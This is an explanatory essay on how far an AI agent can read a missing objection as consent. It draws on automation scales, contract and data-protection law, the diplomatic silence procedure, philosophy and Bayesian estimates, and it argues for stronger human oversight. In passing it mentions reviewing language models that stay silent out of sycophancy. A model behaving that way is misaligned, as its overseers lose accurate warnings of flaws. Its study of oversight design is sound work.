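# Reading silence as consent in AI oversight across cultures and workplace hierarchies

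## What a missing objection is and when an AI system meets one

A missing objection is the lack of a "no" from someone who heard about a plan and could have answered. An AI system meets one when it announces what it is about to do and nobody replies. The silence may mean that people agree, but people also stay silent because they are polite, afraid of a superior, busy or away from their desks. How often they do so differs between cultures and between workplaces. This matters for AI safety because many safeguards work only if an overseer, meaning a person entitled to stop or correct what an AI system does, speaks up.

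A software company might use an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and carries out tasks by itself, to look after its databases. One morning the agent posts in the team's chat channel that it will migrate the customer database to a new server at 5 p.m. unless someone objects. The manager writes "looks good". A junior engineer in another country realizes that some payments recorded after the move will go missing, because the billing job for customers in that country still writes to the old server every evening. The engineer says nothing, so at 5 p.m. the agent has one approval, no objections, and no information about the billing job.

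The hours between the message and 5 p.m. are an objection window, a set period after which the system acts unless someone has objected. The manager's reply is express approval, a stated "yes" to a particular action before it happens. The manager has never heard of the billing job either, so the approval covers less than it seems to. After the reply, an objection from the engineer would contradict the manager in front of the team rather than just correct a piece of software.

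### What the engineer's silence could mean

The agent cannot tell from the channel which of these is true:

- The engineer agrees with the plan.
- The engineer is indifferent and would accept the move or a delay.
- The engineer has not read the message. 5 p.m. at headquarters may be the middle of the night elsewhere.
- The engineer has read it but has no time to check the details or write a reply.
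- The engineer doubts having the standing to object. "Someone" could mean anybody in the channel, or only the people who own the database.
- The engineer thinks it impolite to point out a mistake in public.
- The engineer is afraid of what the manager will do.
- The engineer has already objected, in a form that the agent missed, for instance by asking in another thread whether the billing job moves over too.

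Agreement is only one reason an engineer might stay silent, though indifference is enough for most practical purposes. If the engineer slept through the whole time allowed for objections, there was strictly no missing objection, because the engineer could not have answered. The channel still looks the same as it would if the engineer had read the message and chosen not to reply.

A read receipt would be weak evidence that someone had noticed a problem in a plan. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviewed research on pilots who supervise automated aircraft. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. An engineer who opens a long migration plan can similarly overlook the line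 that matters.

### Withheld disagreement and unnoticed misunderstanding

The engineer in the example knows about the disagreement but doesn't mention it. A disagreement can also exist without anyone knowing. Suppose the agent plans to migrate the live database, but the engineer takes "the customer database" to mean the test copy. The engineer sees nothing to object to, and the migration goes ahead.

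Linguists discuss both problems in terms of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary, who knows there is no king, withholds the correction and answers "65" to spare Peter's feelings, he keeps his false belief and also comes to believe that Mary shares it. A listener who was unsure about the French constitution might instead accept Peter's assumption, which linguists call accommodation, and then nobody present could notice the error. The agent's message relies on a similar assumption, that nothing will write to the old server after 5 p.m., and a reader who has never heard of the billing job will probably accept it along with the rest of the message.

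The two problems need different remedies. A private message or an anonymous form might bring out what the engineer is holding back. It wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding, because an engineer who has the wrong database in mind will sincerely call the plan fine. A more specific plan that names the server and lists every job that writes to it is more likely to expose the mistake.

People may hold back an objection to protect face, meaning their own or the other person's public self-image. Contradicting someone openly threatens face, and Lachenmaier and colleagues cite studies in which speakers from various cultures tend to avoid doing so. They also cite evidence that people use face-saving moves with robots, which have no self-image to protect. So the engineer may have stayed silent out of politeness even though software wrote the plan. Indirect communication means conveying a message through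 hints, questions or pauses and leaving the listener to work it out. For example, an engineer who asks "Does the billing job move over too?" may want information or may mean "stop".

Power distance is how much people in a group expect and accept unequal power, including whether subordinates may contradict superiors. Researchers often estimate it from surveys. Because it describes groups, the agent could not tell why this engineer was quiet today from even a good estimate for the engineer's country. Employee silence is knowingly withholding a concern or an idea at work. It covers the engineer who spots the billing problem and says nothing, whatever the motive, but not an engineer who misread the plan or never opened it.

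### Waiting for a yes or acting without a no

Designers of automation distinguish two basic arrangements, using terms from aviation. Under management by consent, automation acts only after a person approves. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, automation acts unless a person vetoes. The database agent works by exception, so it moves the data if the whole team stays silent, whereas under management by consent it would leave the data where it is.

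Both arrangements are on the scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised for the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The table paraphrases that version, and its right-hand column follows from the definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | What follows if the human says nothing |
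|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action by the computer |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action by the computer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action by the computer |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action by the computer |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action by the computer |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
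| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | The action has already happened |

Management by consent is level 5, and management by exception, in the sense of a veto, is level 6. Later versions of the scale also separate the two. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, distinguishes execution "upon user approval" from allowing the user "a limited time to veto". Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, shortens the scale to five levels for weapons but keeps "must approve" and "restricted time to veto" as separate levels.

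The database agent works at level 6, so the migration would have gone ahead without the manager's "looks good." At level 5 the reply would have mattered, but the flaw could still have got through, because the manager's "yes" might have been all the agent needed. A rule that requires approval must also specify who has to give it and what that person has to know.

Some actions are too urgent to wait for approval, though a database migration rarely is. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which automation may have to start because the operators have failed to.

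*Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before acting, and most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it, under high time pressure, under high workload and for less critical tasks. But according to Olson, most breakdowns in coordination between people and automation occur when workload and time pressure are high and the situation is unfamiliar. A 1999 simulator study also found that time pressure made pilots significantly worse at detecting problems in how automation carried out instructions from air traffic control. Pilots therefore lean towards relying on a veto in conditions where they are less likely to notice that they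 should use it.

Low stakes are a better reason for acting without a yes, and stakes depend partly on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from approval. Requiring a human's approval is a choice about how the interaction is designed, while reversibility is a property of the action and depends on the tools and on how difficult or expensive it is to roll back. If the agent keeps the old server running and can merge late payments afterwards, misreading the engineer's silence may mean an afternoon of extra work. If it wipes the old server at 5:05, the payments may be lost. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. Under that advice, the agent could not carry out a risky migration by consent or by exception. It would recommend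 the migration, and a person would carry it out.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of a single line, so more of one looks like less of the other. The paper puts the two on separate dimensions and aims for high levels of both. An agent that prepares and runs a whole migration, but starts it only when the right person says yes, would fit that aim.

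The level can also vary within a job. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) splits a task into parts and gives each part its own degree of authority. Under "approval" authority, the subordinate must wait for a yes. Under "override" authority, it may proceed, perhaps after an agreed waiting period, until the supervisor steps in. The database agent could have override authority for copying the data and approval authority for switching customers to the new server, so that silence could not trigger the switch, the step that loses payments.

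These ideas have passed into the design of AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank. It adopts the levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. For the approver level, the framework lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem. When a user approves an action without paying attention, the agent may learn no more about whether they object than it would from silence.

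The word "exception" also needs some care. In the nuclear guidance of O'Hara and colleagues, "operation by exception" means that automation does everything until particular circumstances arise, when operators must approve critical decisions. The operators' role is then close to the approver's. But the automation has to recognise the exceptional case, whereas the 5 p.m. message leaves this to whoever happens to read it.

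### One user, a team, or other AI agents

When one user works with one assistant, the user has usually asked for the work and knows who may stop it. There is no audience and often no boss, so fear is a less likely reason for silence than absence, inattention or a misunderstanding. Inattention is plausible given the aviation record. Olson reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots took fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to step in when necessary. The product determines whether an assistant waits for an absent user or proceeds when a timer runs out.

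When an assistant serves a team whose members differ in rank, as in the database case, silence can have any of the meanings listed. The team may see the assistant's plan as the manager's from the start, especially if the manager set the assistant up. The silences in the channel are also not independent, so if ten engineers all saw "looks good" before deciding whether to write, the assistant should not count them as ten separate checks. The team may even be in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately disagree but each believes that the others agree.

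AI agents can also review one another, as when one writes a migration plan and another checks it. Miller deliberately leaves open whether the supervisor or the subordinate is a human or a machine, so the same two designs apply, but the reasons for silence differ. A reviewing agent that reports no problem may have found none, or it may have crashed, worked without the file that mentions the billing job, or run on the same model as the planning agent and missed the same thing. Something like politeness may also keep it silent, since Lachenmaier and colleagues list sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the other party says, among the known faults of language models.

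The silence of automated systems misled people long before language models existed. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco. The autopilot used increasing control force to hold the wings level but gave the crew no clear sign of how much. When they switched it off, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. A language model can at least state its doubts in words, but the workflow has to prompt the model for them and record the answer. If the workflow records every review without a complaint as "passed", the manager will read a missing objection as express approval.

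## When law, diplomacy and philosophy count silence as consent

The database agent announced what would happen unless the other party objected. English judges ruled on a case of this kind in 1862, and diplomats routinely adopt texts this way without holding a meeting. Their rules don't govern a team's chat channel, but they show which conditions must be met before silence can change anyone's rights, and the migration case meets few of them.

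### Contracts

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. They misunderstood each other about the price, so the uncle offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John was busy with auctions on his farm and didn't answer, but he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by accident, and the uncle sued him. The uncle could win only if he already owned the horse, and the judges held that he did not. John had meant his uncle to have it but had never told him, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale that John could escape only by writing back.

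The rule that survives from the case is that a person who makes an offer cannot put the other side under a duty to refuse it. Lawyers sometimes cite the case for the rule that silence can never be acceptance, which is too broad. John also gave the auctioneer an instruction, and later commentators have argued that this conduct was enough to accept the offer. In *Rust v Abbey Life* (1979), the Court of Appeal inferred acceptance from a customer's failure to reject an insurance policy for seven months. The agent tries to impose a duty to refuse through its message. Nobody on the team had agreed beforehand that silence until 5 p.m. would count as consent.

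American law starts from the same rule. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law, lists exceptions, and the Idaho Court of Appeals quotes it in *Vogt v. Madden* (1985). One covers people who take the benefit of services that they could have refused and knew they would have to pay for. The textbook chapter *Exceptions* (2016) describes a carpenter who offers to fix a homeowner's collapsing porch and starts work while the owner says nothing. The owner owes the usual fee. The engineer is in a different position, having received no service and watched no work.

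Under another exception, which looks closer to the migration case, silence can count as accepting an offer if the offeror has said that it will and the silent person intends to accept. The engineer had no such intention. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, part of his treatise on contracts, explained that the offeror's announcement isn't enough by itself because the other person has a right to ignore the offer, so the silence stays ambiguous whatever the offer says. Simplified versions of the rule can leave out the need for intention. VITA's *Acceptance by silence*, a page in an IT procurement manual for Virginia's state agencies, treats an agency's silence as "tantamount to acceptance" once the supplier has given it reason to understand that silence may count, and doesn't mention intention. An AI agent built on this shorter version could bind anyone who had read its message.

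Williston also raised the possibility that someone who knows others will misread their silence, and who could prevent the damage "by a word", should lose the right to deny the natural reading. This could count against the engineer, who knows about the billing job and could mention it in one line. But that line would contradict the manager in public, which is harder than Williston's phrase suggests. And even if the engineer is partly to blame, the agent still doesn't know whether the plan is sound.

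The remaining exception, previous dealings, offers the agent its best argument. In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a whip manufacturer had accepted and paid for several shipments of eel skins from the same supplier. It then kept a new shipment for months without responding, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that this could amount to acceptance. *Vogt v. Madden* shows the limit of this exception. Harold Vogt had farmed seventy acres of Bob Madden's land in 1979 and 1980 under oral agreements to split the profits. He told Madden that he planned to grow beans there in 1981, and by his account Madden did not object. Madden then leased the land to someone else. A jury found for Vogt, but the Idaho Court of Appeals set aside the damages for 1981. Each of the earlier contracts had followed an express agreement, so the two men's history gave Vogt no reason to treat silence as acceptance.

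A team's history with an agent could support or weaken the case for reading silence as consent. If the agent has posted notices of its plans for a year and engineers have promptly stopped the bad plans, an afternoon without objections is some evidence of consent. If every earlier migration waited for a named person's approval, the history counts against relying on silence this time.

International sales law also sometimes treats silence as acceptance. Article 18(1) of the UN sales convention provides that "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance", but the words "in itself" allow for exceptions. According to a digest of court decisions by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2004), practices between the parties or the usages of their trade can give silence a meaning. In 1992 a federal court in New York held that two companies' past dealings obliged one of them to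 object promptly to an offer, and that its delay counted as acceptance.

Usages do not always apply across borders, however. In some German-speaking countries, a merchant who gets a letter confirming an oral deal and doesn't object may have to honor its terms. UNCITRAL reports that in 1998 a court in Dresden declined to apply such a usage to an international sale, because the buyer who had sent the letter had not shown that the usage existed internationally. The migration team has a similar problem. Everyone at headquarters may know that no reply by five means "go ahead", but the engineer works in another country and may never have learned the convention.

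Whether silence counts as consent also depends on whether the silent person has the authority to consent. In *Selectmove Ltd, Re* (1993), an England and Wales Court of Appeal case, a company that owed tax proposed to pay its arrears at £1,000 a month. By the company's account, the tax collector replied that he would have to ask his superiors and would come back only if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing for almost three months, and then the tax authority demanded the full arrears of £24,650. Lord Justice Peter Gibson saw no reason in principle why silence could not accept an offer if the person receiving it had said that silence would mean acceptance, as the collector had. He left the point open because the company lost on the ground that the collector had no authority to accept the proposal out loud, and so could not accept it by silence.

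Most people in the migration channel are in the collector's position. If a junior engineer isn't allowed to approve a database move, ten junior engineers can't approve it by staying silent. Their objections would still be useful, because someone can know that a billing job exists without having the authority to approve the move.

### Personal data

European data protection law is stricter about what counts as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a statement or a "clear affirmative action", and its preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The leading judgment from the EU's Court of Justice, *Planet49* (2019), concerned an online lottery. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed the organizer to track people's browsing for advertising, and entrants had to untick it to refuse. A German consumer federation sued, and the court held that leaving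 the box ticked was not valid consent.

The CJEU reasoned partly that a website cannot tell in practice whether someone who left the box alone had agreed, because that person might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The agent has the same difficulty with an engineer who may never have opened the message. The court also rejected the argument that people had consented by pressing the button to enter the lottery, because consent must be specific to the data use in question. By analogy, the manager's "looks good" doesn't cover a break in billing that the message didn't mention.

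Even an explicit yes may not be valid consent. In its 2020 guidelines interpreting the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer's request for consent without "fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Employers can therefore rely on consent only exceptionally, when refusing has no adverse consequences. The guidelines give the example of a film crew working in an office, where staff who don't want to appear in the video get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until the crew has finished. Because refusing does them no harm, the staff who agree to be filmed consent freely. By this reasoning, the agent would have grounds to doubt the engineer's consent even if the engineer had typed "fine by me" under the manager's message.

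These rules protect people whose personal data an organization wants to use. They don't make a migration unlawful because a colleague kept quiet, and they allow some uses of data without consent. The EDPB points to earlier guidance on cases where an organization can rely on its own legitimate interests, perhaps while letting people opt out. The organization then has to justify its use of the data on the merits and cannot claim that everyone agreed. Similarly, it would be honest to log "no objections received by 5 p.m." but not "approved by the team."

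### The silence procedure in diplomacy

Diplomats have a formal version of the objection window called the silence procedure, in which a draft counts as adopted unless a member objects before a deadline. NATO, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) use it, typically as the last step after members have negotiated the substance.

Under the OSCE's rules, the chair has to propose a silence procedure at a meeting and give the exact time when the silence will end. Any representative can stop the procedure at that meeting. Otherwise the secretariat circulates the text right after the meeting, and a single written objection from any state before the deadline blocks the decision, as does a proposed amendment. The chair then tells every state in writing whether the decision has passed.

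The provision for amendments would suit the migration case. A state that dislikes a draft can propose a different sentence, which is easier to do in front of allies than saying no. If the agent treated any proposed change as an objection, the engineer could write "please move the billing job first" and stop the countdown to approval without telling the manager that the plan was wrong.

The diplomatic setting is very different in other respects. Delegations employ people to read drafts and report on them, and every member has the same formal power to block. Organizations may also restrict the procedure to minor business. The EU Council's rules allow it for tasks such as answering written questions from the European Parliament or appointing members of advisory committees.

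Even so, diplomats also face pressure to stay silent. G. R. Berridge's textbook *Diplomacy* (2010) remarks that a silence procedure relies on a member in the minority fearing that an objection will make it look obstructive and expose it to "the perils of isolation". The same fear makes the engineer's silence hard to interpret. It is useful in diplomacy because the procedure is meant to get a text adopted, and a government that dislikes the text but stays silent to avoid standing alone has made a choice the others can accept. The agent, however, needs to find out whether anybody knows of a fault in its plan, and fear makes people less likely to report one.

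### Simmons's conditions for tacit consent

The philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence can amount to consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He argued against John Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. Simmons thought that tacit consent was real but much rarer than that. In his example, a company chairman moves a compulsory board meeting to another day and asks whether anyone objects, and the members consent by saying nothing.

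That silence counts as consent because the members know the chairman is asking for their consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, know how to object, and can tell when the chance has passed. Objecting is also easy and would not do them extreme harm. Simmons imagined a chairman who asks anyone with an objection to show it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Nobody would take the resulting silence as consent. David Hume had made a similar point against Locke in 1748, comparing a poor man who cannot afford to emigrate with someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

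The migration message does badly on awareness, since some colleagues may be asleep and others unsure whether they are being asked. The consequences of objecting are less clear-cut, because annoying a manager is unpleasant and may hurt a career but is much less severe than losing an arm. If the engineer read the message in time and understood it, the silence might well count as consent under Simmons's conditions. It would not under the EDPB's test, which requires that there be no adverse consequences at all.

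The standards probably differ because they serve different purposes. People often make binding choices under some pressure, and a theory that invalidated all of those choices would count very little as consent. An employer has power over the person it asks, and under the GDPR it can often use another lawful basis if consent isn't available. An agent that can wait until morning or ask the engineer privately is closer to the employer's situation, so the stricter test seems the better model.

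Simmons also distinguished consenting from approving. A board member who hates the new meeting day but does not object when given the chance has still consented.

### Whether silence entitles others to assume agreement

A related dispute is whether a speaker in ordinary conversation may assume that a listener who says nothing accepts a claim. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that, by default, the speaker may. People in a cooperative conversation rely on one another to keep track of their common ground, and a listener who silently rejects a claim lets the others build on something the listener thinks is false. Participants therefore have a reason to signal rejection, and when nobody does, the others may presume that nobody rejects the claim.

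The entitlement is defeasible, so it lapses if the others have reason to think that something else, such as danger, explains the silence. Goldberg recognizes that oppression can keep people from speaking, and treats the resulting false impression that they agree as a further harm to them.

Jennifer Lackey disputes the default of reading silence as consent. In "Silence and Objecting" (2018) and "The Duty to Object" (2020), she argues that whether a person ought to object depends on social status and on what others in the group do. Some people risk far more than others by objecting, and some expect that nobody will believe them. She compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity, which is greater for those who have more and leaves room for choice about when to act. On her account, the duty belongs primarily to the group, so an observer can't assume that a silent member would have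 spoken up if they disagreed. Alessandra Tanesini adds, in "Eloquent Silences" (2018), that people sometimes use silence to express dissent, for example by pointedly not joining in.

Goldberg and Lackey both accept that fear can explain silence. Goldberg's default lets a speaker assume acceptance until something suggests otherwise, while Lackey would have the speaker first consider who is silent and what they would risk by objecting. In the migration channel, the members differ in rank and the manager has just endorsed the plan. These visible signs would cancel Goldberg's default, so the two views differ less there. His default looks reasonable between two colleagues of equal standing who often correct each other.

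Computational linguists have tried to state such defaults exactly. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, studied recordings of a financial advice call-in radio show. She proposed that people in problem-solving conversations follow a collaborative principle that anyone who detects a discrepancy in belief gives evidence of it as soon as possible. If the listener's first chance to respond passes without such evidence, the speaker can infer acceptance.

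Walker's model tracks how well supported that inference is. When a person speaks, the model records five assumptions about the listener: that they paid attention, heard correctly, understood the words, drew the intended inferences, and accepted the claim or proposal. All five begin as "hypotheses", the weakest of three grades. Any reply that isn't a rejection raises them to at least "defaults". If a caller repeats the advice ("Put that in a 2 and a half year"), the assumptions that they paid attention and heard correctly rise to the strongest grade, direct linguistic evidence, but acceptance remains a default. The model gives a conclusion the same grade as the weakest assumption it depends on.

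Later evidence can overturn the inference, even without a "no". In one of Walker's examples, A says there's a man in the garage and B answers, "There's something in the garage." The reply is logically consistent with A's claim but implicitly rejects part of it, because B would have mentioned a man if B believed there was one. Walker's model ranks that implication as a default, which outweighs the hypothesis that B accepted the claim. Tone of voice also matters. Of 67 replies in her recordings that restated what the other speaker had just said, 43 ended on a middle or low tone and signaled acceptance, while 24 ended on a high rise, as a question does, and did not. A chat message lacks this cue unless the writer adds a question mark.

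Walker's model gives the agent very little basis for treating the engineer's silence as acceptance of the migration. Walker built it for two people talking, where a reply normally comes within moments. The engineer has not replied at all, so the agent's assumptions remain hypotheses, including the first, that the engineer paid attention. A question about the billing job would count as evidence against acceptance if the agent read it the way a person would.

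### Evidence and permission

When an established practice treats silence as binding, the person who benefits rarely gets to decide what silence means. The silent party has usually helped set the rule, either by joining an organization that uses it or by repeatedly dealing that way. That party also knows about the proposal and has the standing to accept or refuse it. The agent's message falls short because the agent wrote the rule and the proposal at the same time. If the team had agreed months earlier that a migration could go ahead unless named owners stopped it within one working day, the same silence in the channel would give the agent more authority to proceed.

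Silence that counts as consent does not necessarily carry more information about what someone thinks. Silence can be evidence of a person's view, and it can also be an act that gives permission, but either can occur without the other. John Felthouse wanted his uncle to have the horse, so anyone who inferred that he agreed would have been right, but his silence did not transfer ownership. A government that privately opposes a text and lets the deadline pass has allowed its adoption, although anyone who inferred support would be wrong.

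Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, draw a related distinction for robots, using the American law on intentional harms such as battery. Actual consent is a state of mind in which the person is willing. Apparent consent exists when the person is unwilling but the other party reasonably believes otherwise, and it can protect that party from liability. In one example, a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route through a part of town that she connects with past trauma. The driver may have a legal defense, but Sarathy and colleagues think he should notice if she looks away from the window, and consider another route. The defense also depends on what the person relying on it knows. Someone who shakes a stranger's hand can usually rely on custom, but not after learning that the stranger objects to touch. Similarly, an agent that had seen the engineer's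 question about billing in another thread could no longer reasonably believe that the engineer was content.

They also describe presumed consent, in which a person has not agreed but would have if asked, as when a bystander pushes a child out of the way of a car. An agent that copies data off a failing disk at three in the morning might appeal to this idea, but an agent running a scheduled migration cannot, because it has time to ask.

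Whether the database agent may act depends on what the team has authorized and who has the right to refuse. Silence in the channel is stronger evidence that the plan is sound the more often people who disagree would have said so. If the team had adopted the one-day rule and the engineer were a named owner, silence could permit the migration and make the team responsible for the result. The payments would still go missing, because permission gives the agent no information about the billing job.

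## How much a missing objection should change an AI system's beliefs

The engineer's silence left a flaw hidden, but silence still carries some information because the engineer might have written back. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much.

### One silent engineer

Suppose the database agent posts 1,000 plans, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. The one engineer who reads the channel never objects to a sound plan and has a 30% chance of both spotting and reporting the flaw in a bad one. The agent can expect 30 objections and 970 silences, with 70 flawed plans among the 970. An absence of objections should therefore lower the agent's estimate of the chance that a plan is flawed only from 10% to about 7.2%.

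The general formula uses three quantities. Let a be the prior chance that the plan is acceptable and r the chance that the person saw it and recognized any flaw. Let v be the speak-up rate, the probability that a person who disagrees says so before the window closes. If nobody objects to acceptable plans, an acceptable plan always meets silence. A flawed plan meets silence unless the person both recognizes the flaw and speaks up, which leaves a probability of 1 − rv. Bayes' rule then gives:

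P(flawed | silence) = (1 − a)(1 − rv) / [(1 − a)(1 − rv) + a]

With a = 0.9, the chance of a flaw after silence is 2.2% when rv = 0.8 and 7.2% when rv = 0.3. When rv = 0, the engineer either never recognizes a flaw or never reports one, and the chance stays at 10%. These inputs are illustrative. Researchers have measured speak-up rates in workplaces and laboratories, but an agent would need the rate for its own team and the kind of plan it is proposing.

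Only the product rv affects the agent's belief, but what the agent should do next depends on r and v separately. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 flawed plans and objects to 30. If the engineer recognized every flaw but reported only 30% of them (r = 1, v = 0.3), they know about the other 70, so it is worth asking them in private. If they recognized only 30% of the flaws and reported all of those (r = 0.3, v = 1), asking would not uncover the rest.

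An agent can't estimate rv from the number of objections alone. Thirty objections to 1,000 plans could come from a team that reports 30% of 100 flawed plans or from one that reports all of 30 flawed plans. An unopposed plan has a 7.2% chance of being flawed in the first team and no chance in the second. To tell the two apart, the agent has to learn of flaws that nobody reported, for example from later incidents or from an audit of some plans that passed without comment.

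The formula also changes if people sometimes object to good plans. If the engineer objects to 10% of acceptable plans and rv is still 0.3, the chance of a flaw after silence is 8.0% rather than 7.2%. Similarly, if a manager writes "looks good" under nearly every sound plan and hesitates over the others, that manager's silence should raise the agent's estimate of the chance of a flaw.

### Five silent engineers

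Suppose five engineers read the channel, each with a 30% chance of noticing and reporting a flaw (rv = 0.3). If they act independently, the probability that all five stay silent about a flawed plan is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, and the chance that an unopposed plan is flawed falls to 1.8%. If they all defer to the same manager, so that they either all speak or all stay quiet, their silence is no more informative than one engineer's, and the chance remains 7.2%. If they follow the manager half the time and otherwise decide independently, the chance is 4.6%.

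Treating engineers as independent causes a larger error as the channel grows. If ten engineers all follow the manager, the chance of a flaw is 7.2%, but an agent that treated them as independent would put it at 0.3%. The agent could become more confident just by adding people to the channel who would never contradict the manager.

Shared ignorance has the same effect as shared deference. If only people in one country know about the billing job, the engineers at headquarters will all miss the flaw, however freely they speak.

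Silences can also be correlated because the agent doesn't know what kind of team it is working with. Suppose it is equally likely to have joined an outspoken team, where each person has rv = 0.6, or a team where nobody ever objects, so the average rv is 0.3. For one silent person, the agent can use that average and get 7.2%. For five silent people, the correct figure is 5.3%, not the 1.8% that the average would give, because five silences also make it more likely that this is the quiet team. This is true even if the five people decide independently of one another. An agent that works across several countries or companies will often not know which kind of team it has joined.

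*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a general way to infer what people want from many kinds of behavior, including doing nothing. The method combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if the signals are independent given the person's true preferences. A manager's public approval breaks that condition, because it makes every later objection less likely whether or not the plan is sound.

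### Asking or acting

A 7.2% chance of a flaw might be acceptable for one action and reckless for another. Suppose asking a direct question causes a loss of 5 units, counting the delay and the time of the person who answers, and a flawed plan causes a loss of 100 units. If the question would reveal any flaw in time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a flaw times the loss from a flawed plan is greater than the loss from asking. In this case, it should ask when the chance of a flaw is above 5/100, or 5%. If a flawed plan would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold drops to 0.5%. These losses are illustrative too.

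| Who stayed silent | Chance of a flaw | Flaw costs 100 | Flaw costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, rv = 0.8 | 2.2% | Act | Ask |
| Five independent people, rv = 0.3 each | 1.8% | Act | Ask |
| One person, rv = 0.3 | 7.2% | Ask | Ask |
| Five people who follow one manager, rv = 0.3 | 7.2% | Ask | Ask |
| Anyone with rv = 0 | 10% | Ask | Ask |

At the higher stakes, silence is rarely enough. With a 10% prior chance of a flaw, one engineer would have to catch and report more than 95% of flaws before the agent could proceed without asking. At the lower stakes, the engineer would have to catch and report a little over half.

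Under this rule, asking is less worthwhile if the answer is unreliable. If a question would reveal only half of the flaws, its benefit halves and the threshold at a loss of 100 doubles to 10%. A 7.2% risk would then not justify asking that person that question, but the plan would be no safer. The agent could look for a better question or a better-informed person, or keep the old server running so that a mistake does less damage. If the expected loss is greater than the expected benefit, it should drop the plan.

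Under Jeon and colleagues' rule for choosing among kinds of question, the robot estimates how much it can expect to learn from each kind about the person's preferences, then picks the most informative after allowing for the burden of asking. In their simulations, asking for demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot had little information, and asking for comparisons between two options worked best later. In the migration, the agent would probably learn more from asking "Which jobs write to the old server after 5 p.m.?" than from asking "Any objections?", because a person can answer the first question without criticizing anyone.

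*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor to make this kind of decision for coding agents. Before the agent takes a step, the monitor can allow it, send it back with advice, or ask a human a question and pause the work until they answer. The monitor learns from evidence about how past runs turned out, but in use it has to decide before it can see the outcome. It allows a step when there is too little evidence that intervening would improve task completion. A rule based on expected loss would count the payments lost in the billing problem, but this standard could miss them because the agent can still complete the migration.

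### Learning a person's habits

When machine-learning researchers let people train software agents with praise and blame, the trainers often gave neither. Some earlier systems ignored these silences, and others scored them as zero.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied what trainers meant when they gave no feedback. Online participants taught a virtual dog to chase rats, and after each attempt they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions in the first two studies, trainers usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent about wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. In only 6 did they usually punish wrong moves and stay silent about correct ones, which is the pattern the database agent assumes when it asks for objections. The studies recruited some dog trainers, who often work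 by reward alone. Among paid participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most responded to both right and wrong moves, but trainers who only punished were still rare.

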